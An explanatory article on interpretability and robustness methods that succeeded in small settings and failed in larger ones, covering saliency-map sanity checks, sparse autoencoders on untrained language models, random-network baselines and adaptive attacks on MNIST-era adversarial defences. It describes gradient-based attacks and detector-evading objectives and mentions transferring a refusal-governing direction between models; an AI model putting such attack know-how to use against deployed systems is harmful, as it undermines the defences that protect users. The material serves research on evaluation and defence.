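# Interpretability and robustness methods that worked in small settings and failed in larger ones

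## What counts as a small setting, and what counts as failing to carry over

Interpretability methods are techniques for explaining how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Robustness methods are techniques for keeping those outputs correct when the inputs change, whether by accident or on purpose. Researchers in both fields usually try a new method first in a small setting, meaning a dataset, network or task much smaller or simpler than the ones the method is for. Some methods carry over, meaning they keep working under an equally strong test in a larger setting. Many others have done badly there, for widely varying reasons.

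According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), it "remains uncertain" whether techniques from smaller models transfer to frontier systems, the most capable current models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about research that aims to explain completely how a network works, because its results still come mainly from controlled, small-scale settings.

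### What the two kinds of method promise

In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) imagine ten AI doctors who all diagnose stomach cancer and recommend chemotherapy. Before agreeing to treatment, most patients would want someone to point out the tumour on the scan. A saliency map offers something similar, a picture marking the parts of an input on which, according to the method, the network's output depends. Researchers use other interpretability methods to look at the computation inside the network, hoping to predict or control what it will do.

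Robustness methods address both accidental and deliberate changes in a model's inputs. As an example of the accidental kind, photographs of trains nearly always show rails, so a classifier can score well by recognising rails, but it will then go wrong on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different source or mix than the training set. Deliberate changes produce adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. A defence is a method meant to prevent such errors. The demanding test of a defence is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack for it.

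A failed defence is easier to detect than a false explanation. When a defence fails, the network gives a wrong answer, and anyone who can label the picture can see that it is wrong. But nobody has a correct account of how a large network works to compare an explanation against, so a false explanation can look as good as a true one. Much of the trouble with interpretability methods comes from this.

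### The usual test beds

A handful of datasets and models recur throughout this literature.

| Test bed | One input | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | greyscale handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers) | 70,000 images, 10 classes |
| CIFAR-10 | colour picture of an animal or vehicle, 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) | 60,000 images, 10 classes |
| ImageNet, competition subset | colour photograph, often cropped to 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers) | 1,281,167 training images, 1,000 classes |
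| GPT-2 small | up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) | about 124 million parameters in 12 layers |
| Larger open language models | longer texts | from about 1 billion to tens of billions of parameters |

Mucsányi and colleagues explain that "ImageNet" can mean either the full collection of 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories or the competition subset, which most papers on image classifiers use. The organisers never released the labels for the subset's test images, so researchers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, and many have also tuned their models against them. Accuracy was notably lower on new images that Recht and colleagues collected by the same procedure, so even this large test bed is imperfect.

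GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the smallest of the four GPT-2 models and a common subject of interpretability research. A model with 72 billion parameters is nearly 600 times its size.

Mucsányi and colleagues roughly define a toy dataset as one with up to about 1,000 numbers per example and up to about 100,000 training examples, and a large-scale dataset as one with at least about 10,000 numbers per example and a million training examples. MNIST is toy by both measures and ImageNet is large-scale by both. CIFAR-10 has few enough examples to count as toy, but the size of its images falls between the two ranges.

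A setting can be small in several ways that need not go together. The input can be small, and so can the number of classes. Adding classes does not necessarily make the data richer. Three MNIST digits glued side by side give 1,000 classes, as many as the ImageNet competition, yet each image still contains only pen strokes on an empty background. The data can also be simple regardless of their format. Fashion-MNIST, a 2017 replacement for MNIST, keeps the image size and the ten classes but shows clothing instead of digits, so a method that works on one and fails on the other fails for some reason other than image size or number of classes. The network can also be small, as GPT-2 small is compared with its successors.

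Finally, the experimenter may have put the structure there. In one study that Mucsányi and colleagues describe, researchers covered parts of two-digit MNIST images and tested whether a network would represent the damaged images as uncertain. For a "52" with nearly the whole 5 hidden, the network spread its guess over 52, 32, 22, 42, 12 and 72, which is about what a person would do. The researchers knew this was right because they had covered the images themselves. They had also trained the network on images with the same kind of damage, an advantage it would lack with photographs that are unclear for unplanned reasons.

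### Activations, features, probes and autoencoders

A network processes an input in layers, and the vector of numbers that a layer produces for an input is called an activation. In GPT-2 small, the activation passed from one layer to the next has 768 numbers per token. A neuron is a unit in a layer that produces one of the layer's numbers.

Early interpretability researchers hoped to interpret neurons one at a time. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron for this, whose value is large whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero otherwise. Changing that value by hand makes the model talk more or less about blue things. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues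 stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough dimensions for every feature.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Researchers often assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space, a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present in an activation to varying degrees. But they use the term loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists papers that apply the term to individual neurons, to the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, and to the nodes of a circuit, a subnetwork that produces some behaviour. The "features" reported in two papers may therefore be different kinds of object.

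A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies the property as present if the total passes a threshold. High accuracy shows that the activation contains the information, but does not by itself show that the network uses it.

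Training a probe requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without that decision. It is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here h is the activation, b is a constant vector, d₁ to dₘ are the directions in the dictionary, and z₁ to zₘ are the coefficients, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. Training minimises the squared difference between the activation and its rewritten version, plus a penalty for using many coefficients (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*). Researchers run a language model on a body of text, record the activations at one place in the network, train the SAE on them, and work out what each direction responds to, usually by having another language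 model write descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is one of the original accounts of this procedure.

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards reconstructing a network's activations accurately with few directions, but has no term for finding the directions the network itself uses. An SAE can therefore score well on its objective and still give a wrong picture of the network. Lamsiyah and colleagues insist on distinguishing a good score from an accurate picture.

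### Why researchers start small

Mucsányi and colleagues note that checking a single idea on a large dataset can take days or weeks, while a toy dataset permits many quick trials and often comes with more detailed labels. They recommend using the toy dataset to learn why a method works, removing whatever turns out to be unnecessary, and taking only the simple remainder to real data. But quick trials also make it possible to tune a complicated method with many adjustable settings until it reaches an excellent score on MNIST, and that much tuning is impractical on a dataset where each trial takes a week.

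Methods that look inside a network need more computation as the network grows. SAEs can be orders of magnitude larger than the language models they are meant to explain, according to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) recounts that Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and that Templeton and colleagues later extracted about 34 million from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Groups outside the large companies reach the limits sooner. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of two models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but for the model with 8 billion parameters it covers only the first nine layers, at one of three places within each layer.

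A toy model is a tiny network or artificial dataset built so that the right answer is known in advance. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues, who generated artificial activations from 128 known directions and counted how many of them different SAEs recovered. One common type of SAE, which keeps only the K largest coefficients for each input, recovered 98.4% of the directions with K set to 20 and 23.4% with K set to 50. Nobody can make this measurement on a language model, because nobody has a list of its true directions. The percentages are also of little help in choosing K for a language model.

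### Telling the failures apart

The phrase "does not scale" covers several different ways that a method can do well in a small setting and badly in a larger one. Three questions help to distinguish them.

To count as failing to carry over, a method should first have passed a strong test in the small setting. For interpretability, a strong test usually includes a null baseline, in which researchers randomise the thing to be explained and check that the method scores badly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment of this type, in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain, and the standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to emotion. Some saliency maps likewise remain plausible after researchers randomise the network's weights. The paper sorts such errors into four kinds, none of which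 depends on size. An estimate may vary from run to run, an explanation may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the quantity measured may not be the one that the claim is about.

A strong test also compares a method with alternatives that were tuned just as carefully. Class activation mapping, a 2016 technique, locates an object in an image using a classifier trained only on class labels. Several successors were each reported to work better. Choe and colleagues reran the original and five successors with the same networks and the same tuning effort. In the version of their results that Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce, the original averaged 61.2 across three datasets, and the successors scored between 59.2 and 60.9.

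It matters whether the larger setting was tested in the same way as the small one, because moving to a larger dataset often also changes the network, the tuning budget and the measure of success. Any of these changes can produce an apparent failure or hide a real one. Mucsányi and colleagues give an example from research on comparing images. A new training objective appeared to beat its rivals, but the researchers had run it on a newer type of network (ResNet-50) than the rivals (GoogleNet and Inception), and their table did not mention the difference. Readers could not tell how much of the gain came from the objective.

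The hardest of the three questions is which property of the small setting the success depended on, because answering it takes an experiment that changes one property and leaves the rest alone. Fashion-MNIST is useful because it makes such an experiment possible.

"Failure to carry over" covers at least five cases. In one, the method relied on a peculiarity of the small setting. For example, a defence that rounds every pixel to black or white works on MNIST because the digits are already almost entirely black and white, but colour photographs are not. In another, the original test was too weak and the method had not worked in the small setting either, which a better test there would have shown with little effort.

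A third possibility is that the result rested on an assumption built into the toy setting. For example, Chen and colleagues also tried an SAE training rule that makes groups of units respond at frequencies the experimenter chooses. It recovered 100% of the true directions when those frequencies covered the ones in the data and 3.9% when they did not. The experimenter knows the right frequencies for an artificial dataset but has to guess them for a language model.

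Some methods scale, in that they run on large models and produce sensible output, but add little to what simpler tools provide. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite CLaS-Bench, which tests how well editing a model's activations can make it answer in a chosen language. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a plain method that subtracts one average activation from another scored 84.5, and the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two were applied at different layers, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the SAE, but it is evidence against the pipeline as a whole.

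In the remaining case, a finding from one model is absent from a larger one, but the cause may be a difference in model family rather than size. The two models often come from different developers, who trained them on different data with different designs. Barez and colleagues point out that independently trained models may learn similar algorithms but store them differently, in which case a finding about the storage would hold only within the family where researchers found it.

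Some evidence suggests that such differences can be bridged. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted maps between the activations of pairs of models, using only unlabelled prompts. They used the maps to move a sentiment probe and two learned directions, one of which governs whether a model refuses a request, from one model to the other. They tested 110 pairs from five families, with models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. How well the probe and directions worked after the move depended on the prompts used to fit the map, and a score for how well those prompts covered the new case tracked the results across more than 16,000 runs. But this finding is about moving finished tools, and a method can carry over even when the tools it produces do not. For example, a probe from one model may be useless in another even though the same way of training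 probes works equally well in both.

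## Randomisation tests: saliency maps and untrained networks

An obvious null baseline for an interpretability method is an untrained network, whose parameters still have their random initial values. If the method gives much the same explanation for an untrained network as for a trained one, the explanation does not describe anything learned in training. Researchers have made this comparison for saliency maps on image classifiers and, more recently, for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models.

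### How saliency methods work

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a list of numbers, and computes a score for each class. Let S(x) be the score of the class that the network predicts. A saliency method produces a map E(x) with one value for each number in the image. The simplest map is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each value in the gradient measures how quickly the score would change if the corresponding number in the image changed slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers from the score to the image.

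Gradient maps tend to look like noise. They can also miss important pixels, because once a network is very sure of its answer, a small change to one pixel may barely move the score. Two common variants bring the image itself into the formula. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient value by the corresponding number in the image (⊙ stands for this number-by-number multiplication):

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

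Integrated gradients averages the gradient over all the images on a straight line between a baseline x̄, usually all zeros, and the real image. It then multiplies that average by the difference between the two:

E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ [∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x] dα

For a linear model S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂) for every image, while the two variants (with a baseline of zero) both give (w₁x₁, w₂x₂).

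Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass instead. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation sends a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit was active on the way forward. Guided Backpropagation adds the condition that the signal itself must be positive:

Rˡ = 1[fˡ > 0] · 1[Rˡ⁺¹ > 0] · Rˡ⁺¹

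Here fˡ is the unit's value in the forward pass, Rˡ⁺¹ is the signal from the layer above, and 1[…] is 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. Discarding the negative signals gives a much cleaner picture, often a crisp outline of the object.

GradCAM produces a coarser map. It takes the grids of numbers from the last convolutional layer (one that slides small filters across the image), multiplies each grid by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps only the positive values. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail. SmoothGrad averages any of these maps over several noisy copies of the image.

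For years researchers compared saliency methods mainly by looking at the maps. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that the papers introducing these methods offered no quantitative evaluation, and that the SmoothGrad paper followed earlier work in judging by eye because there were no correct maps to compare against. A map that outlined the bird in a photo looked like a better explanation than a speckled one.

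### The two tests of Adebayo and colleagues

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. Its first test, the model-parameter test, compares the map from a trained network with the map from the same network after its parameters are randomised. The cascading version starts at the top layer, next to the output, and randomises one more layer at each step until nothing learned remains. The layer-by-layer version randomises a single layer and keeps the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

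They ran the test on networks of very different sizes. The largest was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 steps. The small ones were a convolutional neural network (CNN) with two convolutional layers and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. They trained each small network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the CNN reached 99.2% accuracy and the MLP 98.7%.

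To compare two maps, they ranked the pixels of each by value and calculated the correlation between the rankings, once with the signs of the values and once without. For ImageNet they added two measures of visual similarity. All of these measures are close to zero when one of the maps is random noise, so a high value suggests that the two maps are similar.

Gradient maps changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the networks' learned parameters, and the researchers judged that GradCAM maps did too. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps hardly changed on any of the networks or datasets, even with every layer randomised. One of the networks estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Its Guided Backpropagation maps were practically indistinguishable whether its parameters were trained or completely random, so a doctor could not have learned from the trained network's map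 how it estimates age.

The verdict on GradCAM is less certain than the others because it depends partly on which measure one trusts. One of the two visual measures, structural similarity, compares two pictures patch by patch. By that measure, GradCAM ranked next to Guided Backpropagation on Inception v3, among the methods whose maps changed least.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the signs of the map values were kept. After several steps of randomisation, the bird in the test image was still recognisable in the maps, and their correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. This happens because both methods multiply a gradient term by the image, so pixels with large values get large map values of either sign, even when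 the gradient is random. The commonly used display that shows only the size of each value hides the scrambled signs.

The second test, the label-permutation test, randomises the data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that an image of a 7 might have the label 2, and trained networks on the result. The networks memorised these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new images. If a map explains how a network relates pictures to labels, it should look different for these networks than for ones trained on the true labels. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps did change substantially, and GradCAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the digit,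 with some of the signs reversed. An analyst could easily have mistaken the maps from any of these last three methods for a sensible explanation of a network that had learned nothing general.

### Why random networks give plausible maps

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no network or training data, so it cannot explain a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three ImageNet photographs and found them strikingly similar, especially for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Edges often coincide with the object the network has named, so a viewer who expects an explanation can easily mistake them for one.

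Adebayo and colleagues also worked out how a network can act as an edge detector without training. Consider a network that slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Nine filter positions cover each pixel, and the pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform area, every pixel has the same pattern of active positions and so the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern changes, and the edge appears in the map. This can happen with random weights because it does not depend on their values. They only conjecture that something similar happens in deeper networks. In an independent analysis, also from 2018, Nie and colleagues found that under certain conditions Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which would explain the same results.

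Guided Backpropagation was as insensitive to parameter randomisation on the small CNN as on Inception v3, so the problem was weak evaluation at every scale rather than a failure to carry over to larger models. Anyone with an MNIST classifier could have found the insensitivity, because the model-parameter test needs no extra training, only a second copy of the network with random parameters.

MNIST also made the problem harder to see. Its backgrounds are exactly zero, so any map that multiplies by the image is zero there too, and whatever remains has the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues found this effect on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it was particularly strong on MNIST. A clean digit on an integrated-gradients map is therefore weak evidence that the map explains anything.

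### Does the test depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a saliency method should depend on the network, but argue that a method can do so and still fail the randomisation test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map has to highlight the digit. If an untrained network also responds mainly to the digit, a correct map for that network will highlight it too. The two maps will then look alike even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the network. ImageNet photographs usually show one centred object, so the same could happen there.

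They express this as a problem of confounding, where a third factor influences both things under comparison. The task determines how the network was trained and also which images researchers use to test the method. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over several tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

E(x; Mₜ) is the map for image x from a network trained on task t, E(x; M′) is the map from an untrained network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability that an image like x comes from task t. Adebayo and colleagues in effect used a single natural task.

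The rest of Yona and Greenfeld's argument uses three new tasks on which the correct map is known and should differ from an untrained network's map. For the first, they erased the bottom half of half the MNIST images and trained a CNN to tell the damaged images from the whole ones. For the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy. For the third, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes, which included espresso, and they trained a ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy.

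On all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation, like the plain gradient, gave visibly different maps for trained and untrained networks. For the image pairs, the trained network's map marked only the espresso. The maps of an untrained ResNet18 and of one trained only on ordinary ImageNet marked both pictures, as an edge detector would have. So Guided Backpropagation does respond to what a network has learned, at least when the task forces the network to ignore part of the image.

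This refutes the strongest reading of the 2018 result, that Guided Backpropagation is always independent of the network. It is less useful to a developer, who normally has one network and one ordinary task, because on ordinary tasks a Guided Backpropagation map looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything. The averaged criterion is also easy to satisfy, because a clear difference on one contrived task is enough. Yona and Greenfeld similarly conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method, since both pass once it accounts for the task. Their evidence is example maps for two methods, and they did not examine the label-permutation test.

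The architecture also affects the results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) repeated both tests on object detectors, which are networks that find and name several objects in a photograph. For the model-parameter test, they used three detectors and four methods, and scored the maps for 15 images against a checklist of visible properties. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, an older detector. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of integrated gradients scored 5 and both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1. They conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method.

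Guided Backpropagation did best on EfficientDet-D0 because that network contains no ReLU units. The method's distinctive rule therefore never applies, and it reduces to the plain gradient, which had passed the randomisation tests in 2018. The poor result on Faster R-CNN came partly from a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which the similarity measure counted as agreement. The scores are rough, since they rest on 15 images and a subjective checklist, but they show that a saliency method can pass on one architecture and fail on another for reasons that have little to do with size.

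### Saliency evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Randomisation tests are now a standard part of evaluating new saliency methods. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists both tests and notes that Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail them despite doing well on other common measures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascading test to a network designed to be easier to interpret, and reports low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a saliency method whose maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, so it compares maps from a trained and a fully randomised network on 100 ImageNet images. The average correlation was 0.28, and the regions selected by the two maps overlapped by about 4%.

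Researchers have also grown more cautious about the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the cascading version. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites that critique and still runs a randomisation test, but only as a "complementary diagnostic tool", and it randomises just the last three layers of VGG16, an older image classifier.

A method that returned fresh random noise for every network would pass a randomisation test perfectly, because its maps for a trained and an untrained network would have nothing in common. The 4% overlap in *What Pixels Are Enough?* therefore rules out that the method is a disguised edge detector, but it does not establish that the classifier uses the selected pixels. There is also no agreed measure for establishing this. Chaszczewicz notes that later studies found many of the proposed measures unreliable, and that success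 on datasets with known answers does not necessarily extend to real ones. She describes a pattern in which a method first appears in a simple set-up, a broader evaluation then casts doubt on it, and further evaluations contradict each other. User studies have examined the separate question of whether saliency maps help the people who look at them.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

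Researchers commonly judge an SAE by how easily another language model can describe its learned directions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this measure separates a trained model from an untrained one. They used Pythia, a family of open language models for which the developers also published the parameters from before training, and took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they trained SAEs on several layers of five versions:

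| Version | What Heap and colleagues changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Drew all parameters at random, matching the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | The same, but kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output) |
| Step 0 | Used the original random parameters from before training |
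| Control | Kept the trained parameters, but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred |

To score an SAE direction, a language model (here a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1) reads passages in which the direction responds strongly and describes what they have in common. The model then receives this description and passages with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are where the direction responds. A description that captures the pattern leads to correct judgements. Heap and colleagues scored 100 directions from each SAE.

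On the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped at every layer tested, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on other standard measures, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations. By these averages, an SAE on a network that had never been trained on text looked about as interpretable as one on a working language model.

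The directions themselves differed between trained and randomised models. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one direction in layer 12 responded to the word "trainers", both in a passage about tennis coaches and in one about running shoes. A direction that follows a single word is easy to describe and recognise, so it scores well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's strongest responses were spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, but in randomised models it stayed low. Only trained models had directions that responded to many different tokens and still scored well.

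Two mechanisms could produce readable directions in an untrained network. First, text may already have the sparse structure that an SAE recovers, since each word appears rarely. Suppose an activation has the form x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a long list of mostly zero coefficients. Multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the same few coefficients active, so an SAE can still find the new directions. Second, random layers might make activations look sparser than the input was. Heap and colleagues found some support for both mechanisms in small artificial examples and left open which matters more. The control result is consistent with either, because a token that gets a new vector each time has no stable direction to find.

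This result means that a high average description score is not by itself evidence that an SAE has recovered something the model learned. That weakens much earlier work, since such scores were a main argument that SAEs succeed. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not imply that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They also found that, on the 1-billion-parameter model, very small SAEs that reconstructed the activations much worse still got similar scores, so the measure is insensitive to the quality of the SAE as well as to the training of the model.

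The effect of scale distinguishes this case from saliency maps. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a random baseline on a one-layer transformer, and the scores clearly separated the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues likewise found that randomised versions of their smaller models scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The measure itself therefore seems to have failed to carry over to larger models.

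The evidence for that trend is still thin. Heap and colleagues describe the scores of the different versions of the 70-million-parameter model as similar, so the gap there was probably not large. Their SAEs also grew with the models, since each had 64 times as many directions as the activation had dimensions. They suggest that larger SAEs learn more specific directions that are easier to recognise, which would mean that part of the trend comes from the size of the SAE rather than the size of the language model. The good scores of the very small SAEs count against this explanation, but that comparison covers only one model. Bricken and colleagues used a different model and SAE, so their result and the later one differ in more than scale.

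The outcome may depend on the data, as Yona and Greenfeld found for images. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on chess-playing transformers, and the SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be as rare as a particular word, so an untrained network has less structure in its input to pass on.

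### How far the dead-salmon argument goes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats these cases as instances of one statistical problem, and proposes a formal test against random networks. A researcher applies a method to the trained network and records how well the explanation fits, then does the same for B randomised copies. The p-value, which estimates how often a random network would do at least as well, is

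p = (1 + number of random copies that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with B = 20, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold, and about 0.01 with B = 100.

The paper applies this test to linear probes, using 100 randomised copies of the model in each case. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. None was distinguishable from probes on the randomised copies, although the gap grew steadily in later layers. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. A probe on the input embeddings of a small Pythia model already explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of places. After the embeddings passed through randomised layers, a probe still recovered about 38%. Probes on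 the trained layers did slightly better than the probe on the embeddings, and by the final layer the difference between the trained and randomised models was well beyond chance.

These results change how to interpret a probe's accuracy, because much of the information was already in the words and random layers did not destroy it. The sentiment result does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. A sentence containing "terrible" is probably negative, and a probe can detect this from any network that keeps words distinguishable, including a random one. The paper makes this point about parts of speech and suggests that a task whose answer cannot be determined from individual words would be a better contrast. Yona and Greenfeld had proposed the same remedy for images. A random baseline cannot show whether a method works when the task is so easy that a random network also gives the right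 answer.

A baseline with every parameter randomised tests whether training contributed anything, while one that keeps the trained embeddings tests whether training the later layers did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends stating which baseline a study used and why.

The paper's larger claim is that most of these problems share a root cause, non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. It illustrates this with a tiny system in which an input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. One explanation is that the system works through A alone, and another is that it works through B alone. Switching B off leaves the output correct, which seems to confirm the first explanation, but switching A off seems to confirm the second in the same way. Both explanations are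 equally small, so preferring the smaller one does not help. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 shows that the B explanation is wrong, because the output becomes 1, and forcing B to 1 shows the same for the A explanation. A comparison with random networks would not have distinguished the two, because both describe the system's normal behaviour perfectly.

The example is sound, but it relies on knowing in advance which interventions would separate the candidates. The paper acknowledges that finding such interventions is an open problem for large networks, where the redundant parts may vary with the input. The example also fits the cases above poorly. Guided Backpropagation returns exactly one map for a given network and image, but people wrongly took that map to show what the network had learned. The SAE scores measured how easy a direction was to describe, and people took them as a sign of learned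 computation. In both cases, the claim was about something other than the quantity measured. This is another of the four kinds of error that the paper distinguishes, and comparison with random networks was enough to expose it. The argument is therefore more convincing as a reason to run such baselines routinely than as a single diagnosis of why explanations fail.

The recommendation is harder to follow for SAEs. The paper argues that its checks need not take much computation, which is true for probes and saliency maps. But an SAE has to be trained again for every randomised copy and every layer, so even 20 copies would multiply an already large amount of computation. Heap and colleagues reported variation over five random seeds only for Pythia-70m, the smallest model in their study.

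## Adaptive attacks on image defences developed on MNIST

A failed defence against adversarial examples is easier to detect than a false explanation, but defences are still easy to test badly. In 2017 and 2018, several research groups re-examined published defences and found that many reported scores were far too high. Some defences had never worked, even on MNIST, and had looked good only because their developers tested them with weak attacks. Others worked on MNIST because of the way its images look, but failed on colour images.

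### The perturbation budget and the informed attacker

A robustness score means little until someone has fixed how much the attacker may change. This limit is the perturbation budget, usually written ε. In the form that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe as typical, a changed image x′ counts as an adversarial example for an original x if the network misclassifies x′ and

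D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where D measures the distance between the two images. Three measures are common. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L0 is the number of changed pixels. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that an attacker changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1. The L∞ distance is 0.1, the L2 distance is 2.8 and the L0 distance is 784. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 by all three measures. A network can therefore be robust by one measure and fragile by another.

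Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every attack within the budget. Researchers can't try every allowed change, so they run particular attacks and measure the share of images still classified correctly. This share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy because a stronger attack might succeed on more images, so a weak attack can make a defence look better than it is.

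Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which also produces the simplest saliency maps. In an attack, the gradient shows how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a much harder test, takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and keeping the total change to each pixel within ε.

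The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the change. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The defender may keep only a small, easily replaced secret, such as random numbers newly drawn for each input. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks, which exploit this knowledge, the most important part of any evaluation, and give little weight to tests in which the attacker is unaware of the defence.

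### Detectors that failed on MNIST too

By 2017, attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. For each detector they first ran a strong ordinary attack that ignored it, and then, where needed, an adaptive attack. Their adaptive attacks search for the image that minimises

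‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original image. The second is small when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer and the detector accepts the image. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. Such an attack nearly always succeeds eventually, so the useful result is the mean distance it needs, called the distortion. A good defence forces the attacker to make large, visible changes.

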